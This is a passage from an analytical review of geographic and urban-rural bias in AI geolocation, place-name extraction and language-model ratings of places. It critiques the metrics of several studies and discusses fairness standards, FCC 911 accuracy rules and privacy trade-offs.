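Models' location guesses also depend on who is in the picture. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) used image-editing software to add a person to 329 photos with known locations. They made 28 versions of each photo, varying the person's apparent race, gender and clothing. The correct location stayed the same, so a model relying on the scenery should have given the same answer for every version.

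Adding a person to a photo lowered the share of predictions within 2,500 km of the truth by 16% to 25% for general vision-language models and by 33% to 47% for specialized ones. For GeoCLIP, a specialized model, the share fell from 81.9% to 55.3%. To find out why, Niccoli and colleagues masked the person in each edited photo and the same area in the original. They attribute 8.5 points of the 26.6-point drop to scenery hidden by the person, 0.7 to accidental background changes, 8.4 to the person's face, and 9.0 to the person's other visible features, such as clothing.

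The errors often shifted toward the region associated with the added person's group. Among photos that a general model had first placed outside that region, 16% to 24% of the guesses moved into it. For specialized models, the figure was above 28%. Some of these moves would happen by chance, because a guess that changes for any reason can land in that region, and the measure does not subtract them.

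Adding a person to a photo changed GeoCLIP's prediction from a correct region to a wrong one in 26.0% of cases when the scene had a landmark and 33.2% when it had none. If landmarks have the same effect in rural areas, where they are scarcer, a rural photo of someone whose family came from another continent may be especially easy to misplace.

### Place names in humanitarian reports

Aid organizations need to find the places named in reports on floods, wars and epidemics. Software does this by tagging the place names in the text and then matching each one to a location. Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, tested language models on both steps, using 467 English-language documents.

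They measured disparity in the tagging step using two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of real places that the software misses. The false discovery rate is the share of tagged places that are wrong, for instance because "the Ambassador of Argentina" refers to a person rather than a location. For each rate, the disparity is the highest value for any group minus the lowest.

GPT-5 missed 1% to 2% of places on every continent, a gap of one percentage point. An older program, SpaCy, missed 28% in Asia and 6% in Europe, a gap of 22 points. The comparison may slightly overstate GPT-5's advantage, because annotators corrected the reference answers partly by checking them against output from GPT-4o, a related model.

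By the second measure, the disparities remained large. Of the places that GPT-5 tagged in Europe, 73% were wrong, compared with 17% in Africa. Much of this gap probably arises because fewer than 2% of the real places in the documents are in Europe. If the documents named 20 real places in Europe and 500 in Africa, a program that found them all but also tagged 50 false ones on each continent would have a false discovery rate of 71% for Europe and 9% for Africa.

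For the matching step, Cafferata and colleagues built an agent, a language model that can search the GeoNames database repeatedly and use the surrounding text to choose among the results. They compared it with a rule-based system on 969 place names. The rule-based system once placed "central Mediterranean" in Davao, Philippines, possibly because GeoNames lists "central" as an alternative name for that city. The table shows how often each system was wrong by more than 161 km.

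| Income level of the country | Rule-based system | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 25% |
| Lower-middle | 44% | 21% |
| Upper-middle | 42% | 23% |
| High | 65% | 7% |
| Highest minus lowest | 35 points | 18 points |

The agent made fewer errors than the rule-based system in every group and roughly halved the disparity between income groups. The rule-based system did worst in rich countries and best in poor ones, and the agent reversed this order. The disparity measure does not reflect this reversal because it ignores which group is worse off. Errors in low-income countries fell by only five points. By continent, the disparity did not shrink (24 points before and 25 after), and the continent with the most errors changed from Europe to Africa.

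The study therefore gives good evidence that agents are more accurate, but weaker evidence for its claim that underrepresented regions gain the most. It also groups places only by country and continent, so an error about a capital counts the same as one about a village. The agent depends on the GeoNames database, so better reasoning about the text will not give it the coordinates of a village that GeoNames lacks.

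### Locating users in social research

Studies of public opinion now often combine several clues to locate each user. *Not in My Backyard*, a study of attitudes toward homelessness, located roughly 80% of users on X this way. That percentage measures recall, so it doesn't show how many of the locations were correct. It can also hide an urban-rural gap. If 15% of users were rural, a method that located 83.5% of urban users and 60% of rural users would still locate about 80% overall.

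Profiles can introduce another error that doesn't show up in the total. Someone on a farm may list the nearest city because people elsewhere wouldn't recognize the name of the village. A program will read the city correctly and count the user as located, but researchers will treat a rural person's opinions as urban. To detect this, they would need to ask a sample of users where they live, as Kariryaa and colleagues did, and report the errors separately for urban and rural residents.

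## Audits of what language models know and say about places

Audits of language models test whether the models give correct facts about a town, such as its wages or population, and whether they describe its residents fairly. A model may fail either test even if it can correctly locate a photo taken there. Most audits compare countries or cities, as the photo tests do, so they provide little direct evidence about rural areas.

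### How public content reaches a model

Public content can affect a model's answers through training or through a lookup when someone asks a question. In training, a developer collects a large amount of text and adjusts the model to predict the next word. If a thousand pages mention a city's port and one page mentions a village's clinic, the model will probably learn about the port but may not learn about the clinic.

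Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Wikipedia contributes both directly and through the many sites that copy it. OSM consists mostly of coordinates and tags, so it probably matters less for training than for lookups. Outsiders can't measure how much Wikipedia or OSM contributes to most commercial models, because the developers don't disclose their training data.

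Some prompts include map data about the place in question. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, supplemented a point's coordinates with an address and a list of nearby places, both looked up in OpenStreetMap (OSM). For a point in Manhattan, the prompt names a building, an avenue and a community board, plus ten places within 1.4 kilometers. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, used the same format for a point in Turkana, in northern Kenya. There the address is just "Turkana, Kenya", and the first nearby place listed is 10.5 kilometers away. The Turkana prompt has less detail partly because few people live there, but unmapped villages would have the same effect. Gaps in OSM, and repairs to them, can therefore affect a model's answers without any retraining.

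### Which countries training images show

Image collections are easier to examine because some of the largest are public. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) studied three sets of captioned images that developers use to train image generators and vision-language models. The researchers took English captions containing any of 20 common terms, such as "house" or "road". A language model picked out the place names and matched them to countries using the GeoNames database. The researchers then removed images that didn't show the named object.

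The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that gave a location. South American countries accounted for 1.8% and African countries for 3.8%, although Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people. South America's share was much higher among Spanish captions, at 26.4%.

Basu and colleagues found that a country's share of the images correlated strongly with its total GDP (0.82 on average), and they conclude that wealthier countries appear more often. But total GDP measures the size of an economy, not how rich its people are. In the one set for which they give both figures, the correlation was 0.84 with total GDP and only 0.22 with GDP per person, so the images overrepresent large economies more clearly than rich populations.

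Norway appears in more images than Mexico, but its images are less varied, and many show mountains, bridges and scenic views. Similarly, Wikipedia has many articles per resident about rural areas, but few of them are good.

More than half of the English captions gave no location, and their images may come from a different mix of countries than the rest. The study also locates images only by country, so it counts a farmhouse in Iowa and an apartment in Chicago both as American and can't show whether training images underrepresent rural areas.

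### Measuring low ratings of people

Manvi and colleagues asked models to rate the residents of places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. Unlike population figures, these ratings cannot be checked against correct values, so the researchers defined a fair model as one that gives every place the same rating, gives random ratings, or refuses.

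Their bias score multiplies three quantities:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

The rank correlation, ρ, measures how consistently the ratings rise or fall with infant mortality, which stands in for poverty. It is −1 if the ratings always fall as infant mortality rises, and 0 if they have no overall tendency to rise or fall with it. The mean absolute deviation, MAD, is the average distance of the ratings from their mean. The answer rate, a, is the share of requests for which the model gives a rating.

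Suppose three models rate the residents of four towns, listed from the lowest infant mortality to the highest, and never refuse.

| Ratings | ρ | MAD | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | −1 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 5.3, 5.1, 4.9, 4.7 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4, 8, 2, 6 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The first two models rank the towns identically, but the second has a tenth of the bias score because its ratings are close together. The third model's ratings vary widely but don't follow infant mortality. The score is multiplied by the square of the answer rate, so refusals move it closer to zero. If the first model refused half of a longer list of requests and its other ratings kept the same order and spread, its score would go from −2.0 to −2.0 × 0.5², or −0.5.

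Manvi and colleagues used infant survival instead of mortality, which only reverses the sign. The size of the score, averaged over the five topics, ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 70B to 0.54 for Gemini Pro. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The ratings correlated more strongly with infant mortality than with population density, so the bias was more clearly against poor places than against thinly populated ones. Manvi and colleagues note that researchers could put population density into the formula to measure urban bias, but they strongly recommend poverty as the default and use it for the model scores they compare.

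### Ratings in GeoDecisions

Wongso and colleagues applied the score to newer systems in GeoDecisions, a benchmark for decision models. These models choose from a list of labels and give each one a probability, instead of writing text. Developers use them to sort, grade and route large numbers of inputs. Wongso and colleagues tested six decision models on the 2,000 locations that Manvi and colleagues had released.

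All six models rated poorer places lower on all five topics, whether the prompt contained coordinates, an address, or both along with nearby places. The table shows some of the scores for the prompt with all three, including scores for the two general language models that developers used to make four of the decision models.

| Model | Intelligence | Work ethic | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
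| Qwen3.8-27B (base model) | −0.50 | −0.47 | −0.19 |
| pplx-decider-v1.2 (from Qwen) | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.11 |
| GLiDE-27B (from Qwen) | −0.45 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it (base model) | −0.73 | −0.48 | 0.01 |
| KnowLine-31B-Gen1 (from Gemma) | −0.84 | −0.79 | −0.33 |
| Sieve-31B-v3 (from Gemma) | −0.68 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Jev-1.14 | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.19 |

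Wongso and colleagues conclude that the decision models largely inherited their bias from the base models. The intelligence scores support this, since each decision model scores close to its base model. Attractiveness is an exception. Gemma had almost no bias on it, but both models made from Gemma had a clear one, so the extra training must have added it.

GPT-6 Luna's bias score is close to zero mainly because it rates almost every place about 5.0. In a smaller test that gave only the coordinates of 500 locations, its intelligence ratings had a correlation of −0.48 with infant mortality, a MAD of 0.10 and an answer rate of 0.90, which gives a score of about −0.04. Jev-1.14 had a correlation of −0.75, a MAD of 0.59 and an answer rate of 1.00, for a score of −0.44. Jev's score is 11 times as large, although its correlation is only about 1.6 times as strong. Luna's tiny differences might not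 matter to someone reading a single rating, but a program that sorts places by rating would still tend to put the poor ones last.

The score also depends on the wording of the question. When Wongso and colleagues reversed the scale, so that 0.0 meant the most intelligent, Luna's answer rate fell from 90% to 39%. That drop alone cuts the score by about four-fifths, even if the remaining ratings are just as biased.

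Free descriptions of places also differ in tone. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, had three models describe 3,000 street scenes from around the world. Of the 20 regions, nine of the ten with the least positive descriptions were in the Global South. This is weaker evidence of bias than the ratings of residents, because some streets are in worse repair than others. However, the broad regional pattern remained after adjusting for visual similarity.

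### Errors that cluster in space

GeoDecisions also tests how accurately models identify what a photo shows. On a collection of everyday photos, the four open-weight decision models were right 62.8% to 64.4% of the time, compared with 50.1% for an older classifier trained on that collection. But the decision models' errors were three to five times as geographically clustered, so these models were more likely to fail repeatedly in the same areas.

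A score for how much a model's errors cluster geographically needs a correction for overall accuracy. If errors fall at random, about 95% of the photos near any error will also be errors for a model that gets 95% of photos wrong, compared with about 40% for a model that gets 40% wrong. Without the correction, an inaccurate model can look geographically biased even if its errors are random.

Wongso and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the right and wrong answers among the photos' locations and recalculating the score. Shuffling keeps the accuracy the same but removes any geographic pattern, so subtracting the shuffled score leaves only the part due to clustering. The correction can reverse a comparison. KnowLine was nearly always wrong when given only coordinates, and its raw score was 394, compared with 36.5 when it was given the photo. After the correction, the scores were 9.0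 and 21.9.

The corrected score still doesn't show where the errors are. A model could get the same score by failing in remote counties or in a few large cities. Wongso and colleagues suggest that uneven training data may explain the clusters, but they didn't test this.

### City size and the "default city"

In *Big City Bias*, Campanella and van der Goot (2024) asked five models for salaries, the size of local employers and driving times in 384 American metropolitan areas. The most accurate model, GPT-4, was off by an average of 13.2% on salaries in the ten largest areas and 23.4% in the ten smallest. Its average errors on employer size were 68.6% and 244.2%, respectively. The models date from 2023, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models.

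The employer comparison probably exaggerates the gap. If a company has 2,000 workers in a big city and 200 in a small one, a guess that is off by 200 is a 10% error in the big city and 100% in the small one. Salaries are a fairer test because they vary much less between areas. Salary errors were still larger for smaller places, but population accounted for only about 17% of the variation in GPT-4's errors. Every area in the study is metropolitan, so the results can't be extended to rural counties.

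*Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) cites two earlier studies that provide more direct evidence. One found that models answered questions about local knowledge in less depth for rural areas. The other, on environmental justice, found that models performed better for inland and more urban counties than for rural and low-income ones.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, studied what language models assume when someone just says "a city". They gave ten small open-weight models anonymous data on 2,000 real urban centers, one aspect at a time, and asked how typical each was of what people mean by a city. The models' typical city had 500,000 residents, compared with 110,000 for the median center, and was also more built-up and more developed. The real cities closest to it overall were Philadelphia and San Antonio, followed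 by Vienna.

The figure of 500,000 is partly a product of the method. Liu and colleagues took the fifth of centers that a model rated most typical and reported their median size. If a model simply rates larger cities higher, that fifth consists of the largest cities, and its median is the 90th percentile of city size, which is where 500,000 falls. The result shows that the models consider larger cities more typical, but not what size they consider most typical. A preference for larger cities isn't necessarily a mistake, since the median urban resident lives in a city much larger than the median one.

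Size and wealth also explain much of the apparent preference for rich regions. On measures other than size, European cities ranked 14.1 percentage points above the global middle and North American cities 10.3 points above it. After adjusting for population, built-up area, density and human development, Europe's advantage fell to 4.2 points and North America's became a disadvantage of 2.3. Liu and colleagues did not test advice or rural places, though a model that assumes a large, well-equipped city may give poor advice about a small town.

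### Changing only the place in a prompt

When a model is asked about different places, its bias is hard to separate from real differences between those places. A cleaner audit design keeps the task the same and changes only the location.

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models with 100 questions that force a choice between people or organizations from two places without giving a good reason to prefer either. One question asks whether an Israeli or a Mexican company has the friendlier workplace. GPT-3.5 chose one of the two places 95 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times. The tests ran between July and September 2024, so the models were already old when the study appeared.

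The study counts any choice as bias, so a model that chose at random would get the same score as one that always chose the richer country. Many of the questions also require a one-word answer, which discourages responses explaining that the answer can't be determined. Recording which option each model chose and repeating each question with the options reversed would show whether the model favored some regions.

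In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) changed only the user's stated country. They paired each of 100 requests unrelated to geography with each of 193 countries and counted how often the answers mentioned the user's country. For example, when Qwen3-8B was told that the user was in Kiribati and asked for a metaphor about time, it compared time to a tide in Kiribati. The five models tested ranged from Llama 3.1-8B, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all now have successors.

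Llama mentioned the location in 0.04% of answers when the prompt didn't include it, and in 31.7% when both the system instructions and a user profile did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 16.0% of answers when it was in a profile and 3.8% when it was in the system instructions. Such mentions are sometimes welcome, and the counts don't measure whether an answer became worse or more stereotyped. A researcher could use the same design to test for urban-rural differences by asking the same question about careers or health with a village in the profile and then with a city, and comparing the advice.

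### Whether thin content causes the errors

Many researchers attribute language models' geographic errors to a shortage of text about small or poor places. Campanella and van der Goot, for instance, note that a Wikipedia search gives 114,067 results for New York and 1,516 for Eagle Pass, Texas, but they didn't test whether such counts predict a model's errors. New York's metropolitan area has more than 300 times as many residents as Eagle Pass but only 75 times as many results, so Eagle Pass has more results per person.

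Studies that measure text more directly give mixed results. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) compared the cities that a model named with how often they appeared in a large web corpus. Frequency mattered more when the prompt linked cities with "and" than when it used a word for a spatial relationship, so the model was doing more than repeating the most common names. The comparison did not measure how much the model knew about those cities.

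*Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) examined how well models represented the language of 974 local populations. Places with more international air travel, which tend to be larger urban centers, were not represented better. This counts against a simple rule that models serve big cities best, but air travel is only a rough proxy for the amount of text, and representing how people write is different from knowing facts about where they live.

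Nguyen and Lin come closest to controlling for the amount of text, but they studied ratings instead of factual accuracy. They asked seven models how safe it was to walk alone at night in 186 neighborhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, identifying each by name, coordinates or both. With coordinates alone, most models gave almost the same rating everywhere. With names, the ratings partly followed recorded crime, but in Los Angeles they were also lower for neighborhoods with more Hispanic residents, even when crime and income were similar. This pattern remained after they controlled for a neighborhood's Wikipedia page views and how often its name appeared in a public training corpus, so obscurity doesn't explain the lower ratings.

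Models that were better at telling the city's neighborhoods apart also had stronger stereotypes. The comparison covers only seven models of very different sizes, so it can't show that knowledge causes stereotyping. But it suggests that more text about a place could correct a model's facts without making its ratings fairer, especially if much of the text repeats the place's bad reputation.

For lookups, GeoDecisions comes closer to an experiment, because it changes only the added text and keeps the model and the question the same. With coordinates alone, five of the six decision models ranked places by population density rather poorly, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.40. Adding an address from the map instead raised the correlations to between 0.74 and 0.80. Adding nearby places and the coordinates to the address then changed them by no more than 0.04. The address therefore helped much more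 than the list of nearby places, at least on average worldwide.

None of these studies isolates thin rural content in Wikipedia or OSM as the cause of a model's errors. To test this directly, a researcher could add full articles about a random half of rural counties to a small model's training text, then check whether its answers improved more for those counties than for the others. For OSM, a researcher could remove details from the addresses of well-mapped towns until they resembled those of poorly mapped villages, then measure how much accuracy fell.

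### Reinforcement learning in Urban-R1

In *Urban-R1*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce geographic errors by changing how a model learns. Their model receives a satellite image, coordinates, an address and nearby places, then estimates an indicator such as poverty on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. It produces several answers for each place, and training reinforces those closer to the true value than the others. If the true value is 8.5 and the model answers 4.8, 7.0 and 8.4, training makes the reasoning behind 8.4 more likely and the reasoning behind 4.8 less likely.

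The table shows the rank correlation between estimates and true values in regions left out of training. The middle column shows results for the same base model after conventional training on correct answers.

| Indicator | GPT-4o | Conventional training | Urban-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Carbon emissions | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| GDP | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Poverty | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
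| House prices | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The improvement over conventional training is good evidence that the method generalizes better to new regions. The evidence that it reduces bias is weaker, because Wang and colleagues treat a higher correlation as lower bias. A model could rank places well overall and still consistently underestimate incomes in villages. The researchers report no separate results for urban and rural places, and they didn't test ratings of people. The house prices come only from New York, Melbourne and Singapore.

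More training doesn't always stop a model from bringing up the user's country. Col and Chan trained two models on varied neutral answers to prevent this. The training made almost no difference to Llama, and Qwen mentioned the country more often than before.

### Adding a location prior

Wongso and colleagues found a remedy that needs no retraining of the decision model. They multiply its probability for each label by a location prior, which is a separate model's estimate of how likely that label is at the place:

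p(label | photo, place) ∝ p(label | photo) × p(label | place)

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a photo shows one species of frog and a 40% chance that it shows another. If the prior for that location is 10% for the first species and 90% for the second, multiplying each chance by its prior gives 0.06 and 0.36. After rescaling these to add up to 1, the second species has a probability of about 86%, so the answer changes from the first species to the second.

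On one collection of wildlife photos, the prior raised the accuracy of the four open-weight models by 25 to 27 percentage points and lowered their corrected clustering scores from 34–54 to about 7. On another, accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points and clustering stayed about the same or fell. Accuracy rose by only 4 to 6 points on satellite images and did not rise on everyday photos, which makes sense because objects such as chairs look much the same anywhere.

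The prior has to come from labeled examples with known locations, and Wongso and colleagues used a separate prior for each collection. If few people have photographed wildlife in a remote county, the prior may give a low probability to a species that lives there and change a correct identification to a wrong one. The study doesn't report whether this happens more often in rural areas. Wongso and colleagues didn't use the prior for ratings of residents, because those ratings shouldn't depend on location.

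## Measuring fairness, and who gains or loses from location errors

A location system can serve rural people badly and still get a good overall score, because rural cases are a small part of most test data. Other ways of averaging make the gap easier to see, but whether it is unfair depends partly on what people use the locations for. The same kind of error that delays a rescue may also protect someone from surveillance.

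### How an overall score hides rural errors

In their 2017 experiment, Johnson and colleagues reported an overall precision of 20.6% for the text-based algorithm, meaning it placed about one tweet in five within 100 km of its true origin. The table breaks this figure down. They did not report precision for intermediate counties (NCHS levels 3 and 4), but it can be inferred from the other numbers.

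| Counties | Share of tweets | Precision | Correct predictions per 1,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 63.8% | 23.0% | 147 |
| Intermediate | 27.2% | 18.5% | 50 |
| Rural | 9.0% | 9.9% | 9 |
| All | 100% | 20.6% | 206 |

If the algorithm had misplaced every rural tweet, its overall precision would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

Weighting the three groups by their shares of the US population does little to reveal the gap. Rural counties then count for 15.0% of the score instead of 9.0%, and overall precision is about 19.7%. Counting every county equally makes a bigger difference, because nearly two-thirds of counties are rural. If each county matched the average for its group, the score would be about 14%.

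A developer who cares only about the overall score may have a reason to make rural predictions worse. Johnson and colleagues tried several mixes of training data and got the best overall precision, 21.0%, when they replaced a quarter of the rural tweets with urban ones. Urban precision rose from 23.0% to 23.5%, while rural precision fell from 9.9% to 6.8%. The overall gain of 0.4 points could easily be chance, since the baseline's range over five runs was ±1.9 points. The rural loss of 3.1 points is much larger than the baseline's rural range of ±0.4 points.

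Johnson and colleagues conclude that there is a clear trade-off between equity and effectiveness, but their text-based results support this only weakly. Balancing the training data changed overall precision from 20.6% to 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, and training on urban tweets alone lowered both rural and overall precision. The trade-off is clearer for the network-based algorithm, where balancing helped rural users but cut overall precision from 25.0% to 22.2%. A larger training set might have avoided that loss.

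Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues in a draft paper that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, only a choice of which measures to accept and whose interests to put first. These results fit that argument fairly well, because "effectiveness" here means precision on a test set that is 9% rural, and a different test set could favor a different model.

### Averaging over people or over places

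A micro average is taken over all cases, while a macro average gives every place equal weight. Suppose a test includes 90 users from a city and 10 from a small town, and a program correctly locates 45 of the city users and one of the town users. The micro average is 46%, because the program located 46 of the 100 users correctly. The macro average is 30%, the average of 50% for the city and 10% for the town.

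Averaging over users can give a very different result from averaging over cities when one city dominates the data. Mourad, Scholer and Sanderson (2017), in *Language Influences on Tweeter Geolocation*, tested a text-based method on Twitter users writing in 13 languages. For Russian, its precision was 33% averaged over users but 0.6% averaged over cities. Always guessing Moscow gave a slightly higher per-user precision, 34%, although about 70% of the users lived elsewhere.

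The same problem distorts comparisons between languages. The method located 54% of people writing in Turkish and only 11% of those writing in English. Always guessing the most common city also scored 54% for Turkish, so the method's higher score there doesn't necessarily mean that Turkish tweets contain better clues. No city had more than 4% of the English-language users. Across the 13 languages, accuracy was lower where users were more evenly spread over cities, with correlations of −0.87 and −0.69 in two collections of tweets.

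Macro averages can also change which method looks best. In *How Well Did You Locate Me?*, Mourad, Scholer and colleagues (2018) compared 11 systems from a public competition and six methods that they ran themselves, including two simple baselines. For each set, they checked whether the same method came first under micro and macro averages, using three measures for cities and three for countries.

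The winner changed in all six comparisons for the competition systems, but in four of them the new winner was another version of the same team's system. For the other set, the paper reports a change in 67% of the comparisons, but its table shows a change in only three of the six.

The most important reversal was between the teams CSIRO and FujiXerox. FujiXerox's best system named the right country for 88.3% of users, compared with 79.8% for CSIRO's. But when the share of users correctly located in each country was averaged, with every country counted equally, CSIRO's system scored 53.8% and FujiXerox's 51.4%. A news organization looking for eyewitnesses anywhere in the world might therefore prefer CSIRO's system, while an advertiser trying to reach as many people as possible would prefer FujiXerox's.

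Rankings do not usually reverse like this. In their longer 2019 study, Mourad and colleagues found correlations between micro and macro rankings of 0.8 to 0.9 for cities and 0.5 to 0.6 for countries, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They also tested all 55 pairs of competition systems for statistically significant differences. With one combination of measures, six pairs (10.9%) gave significant but contradictory results, so a researcher could have declared either system better.

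The 2019 study recommends reporting both averages, which seems right because macro averages have a weakness too. A town with one test user scores either 0% or 100% and counts as much as a city with a thousand, so a few lucky guesses in tiny places can raise the average. These studies also averaged over cities and countries, so their macro averages don't isolate rural accuracy. The simplest remedy is to report urban and rural results separately, with the number of cases in each.

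### Emergency calls and the 2010 rule change

American regulators had a similar dispute over emergency calls from mobile phones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires carriers to locate 911 callers with a certain accuracy. In 2004 the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials (APCO), which represents people who run emergency call centers, petitioned the FCC to stop relying on statewide accuracy averages, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. APCO International's *FCC Accuracy Requirements for Wireless Carriers* explains that large cities, where carriers could locate phones accurately, would skew the results for rural counties.

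A carrier could, for example, locate 80% of 900 city calls within 100 meters but only 30% of 100 calls from a rural county. Its statewide average would be 75%, so it would pass a 67% standard even though it missed the 100-meter target for most of the rural calls.

The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2010) changed this by requiring carriers to meet the standards in each county or in each call center's service area. One standard in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires carriers that locate phones through the network to be accurate to within 100 meters for 67% of calls. The rule counts only outdoor measurements, and a county average can still hide poor accuracy in a remote valley. But the rule prevents a carrier from using good results in one county to make up for bad results in another.

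### Four standards of fairness in a flood

Suppose that during a flood, rescuers use software that estimates where posts come from and raises an alert whenever it places one inside the flooded area. A city produces 1,000 posts, 100 of them from people in the flood. The surrounding countryside produces 100 posts, 20 of them from people in the flood. The software can miss someone in the flood by placing their post on dry land, or raise a false alarm by placing a safe person's post in the flooded area. The table compares four invented systems.

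| System | City people found (of 100) | Rural people found (of 20) | Total found | False alarms (city, rural) | Correct decisions (city, rural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 12 | 102 | 90, 2 | 90.0%, 90.0% |
| B | 70 | 14 | 84 | 90, 8 | 88.0%, 86.0% |
| C | 97 | 9 | 106 | 90, 8 | 90.7%, 81.0% |
| D | 85 | 15 | 100 | 90, 8 | 89.5%, 87.0% |

**Equal accuracy** favors system A, which is correct for 90% of posts from each place. A public agency might defend this as giving everyone the same quality of service. But the system misses 40% of the rural people in the flood and 10% of those in the city, because most of its rural errors are misses and most of its city errors are false alarms. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang (2022) argues that most prominent statistical measures of fairness equalize some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy is hard to measure and insufficient for equal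 justice.

Another version of this standard requires alerts to be equally likely to be real wherever they come from. According to *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, equal predictive accuracy ensures that a score has the same meaning for each group. A dispatcher would value this because they could trust rural and city alerts equally. System A fails this test because half of its city alerts are real, compared with 12 of its 14 rural ones.

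System B is fairer by the standard of **equal error rates**, because in both places it misses 30% of the people in the flood and raises false alarms for 10% of the people outside it. Goel and Nyarko (2023) list equal error rates among three constraints that many researchers propose for fair algorithms, along with equal rates of favorable decisions and a ban on using characteristics such as race. People left on a roof would probably defend equal error rates, because they care about the chance of being missed and not the software's accuracy on everyone else's posts.

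Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of false alarms to misses across groups. System A raises nine false alarms for every person it misses in the city, but only one for every four it misses in the countryside. Using it therefore means making far more wasted trips to avoid missing a city resident than to avoid missing a rural one. Hellman regards such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself, and notes that making an algorithm more accurate overall reduces the problem.

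These standards usually conflict. System B has equal error rates, but 44% of its city alerts are real, compared with 64% of its rural ones, because a larger share of the rural posts come from the flood. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) discusses this conflict between mathematical definitions. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. Its critics found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and its developer replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups, which can be true at the same time.

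**A minimum level for every group** favors system D if the minimum is finding 75% of the people in the flood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about being treated worse than one should be, regardless of how others are treated. A minimum addresses the second kind, as the FCC's county rule does. It also avoids the problem with system B, which achieves equality by finding fewer people than system D in both places. However, the level is hard to choose, and a minimum permits any amount of inequality above it.

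System C has **the best total result**, finding 106 people. A rescue commander with too few boats might defend it on the utilitarian ground that every life counts equally. However, it finds seven more people in the city than system A and three fewer in the countryside, and the same people may lose out in every flood. The best total also depends on what one counts, since system A makes 990 correct decisions and system C makes 988.

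For rescues, it seems best to start by requiring a minimum level, then using the total to choose among the systems that meet it. A flu map would call for a different choice, because nobody's safety depends on a single post and correct regional totals matter most. None of the four standards works for ratings of residents' intelligence or morality, because those ratings have no correct values.

Location errors also differ from errors in predicting crime because one mistake can affect two places. If the software places a stranded farmer's post on a flooded city street, rescuers miss the farmer and make a wasted trip to that street. Better rural predictions can therefore help city residents too.

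### Privacy and the benefit of being hard to find

These standards treat a correct location as a benefit, but Johnson and colleagues point out that it isn't always one. An algorithm that works badly for rural users makes them harder for surveillance firms to find automatically. Researchers also look for ways to make people harder to locate.

Current image models may give rural people similar protection. Wang and colleagues describe a "Seoul absorption effect", in which models placed many photos from smaller South Korean cities in Seoul.

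The protection is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest, because a correct guess narrows the search to fewer people in a rural area. Based on the 2022 population shares, the average county at the most urban NCHS level has about 1.5 million residents, compared with about 14,000 at the most rural level. Someone who knows a person's county, age and occupation may therefore be able to identify a rural veterinarian but not an urban one. A circle with a 100-meter radius can contain hundreds of apartments in a city but only one house in farming country.

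People also cannot rely on this protection, because the text-based algorithm still located about one rural tweet in ten, and an author cannknow which one. Tweets that name a village are probably the easiest to locate and the most revealing. The same errors affect people who want to be found, such as those asking for help in a flood. Letting users choose whether to share their location would serve both groups better than depending on the algorithm's errors.

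### Measured and predicted harm

Location errors are most clearly linked to physical harm in emergency calls. The FCC's *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* repeats an earlier finding that deaths increase when response times are one minute longer and decrease when they are one minute shorter. If poor location data delay a rural ambulance, they probably cause deaths. This is a prediction, because the finding concerns delays in general and does not count deaths from inaccurate rural locations.

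The evidence on social media in disasters mostly concerns misleading data. Kate Crawford's *The Hidden Biases in Big Data* (2013) describes the more than 20 million tweets about Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The largest number came from Manhattan, and very few came from harder-hit places such as Breezy Point and Rockaway, where power cuts later drained people's phones. A relief agency that sent help where tweets were most common would have sent it to the wrong places, but this example doesn't show that any agency did so. These places are all in New York City, so the problem isn't limited to rural areas.

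Location inference can widen the gap between urban and rural coverage. In the data that Johnson and colleagues used for the text-based algorithm, urban counties had about 1.9 times as many tweets per resident as rural ones. The algorithm was also 2.3 times as likely to place an urban tweet correctly as a rural one. A map of its correct predictions would therefore show about 4.5 times as many tweets per resident in urban counties as in rural ones. A health department that used the map to track flu might notice a rural outbreak late, although the experiment did not test this.

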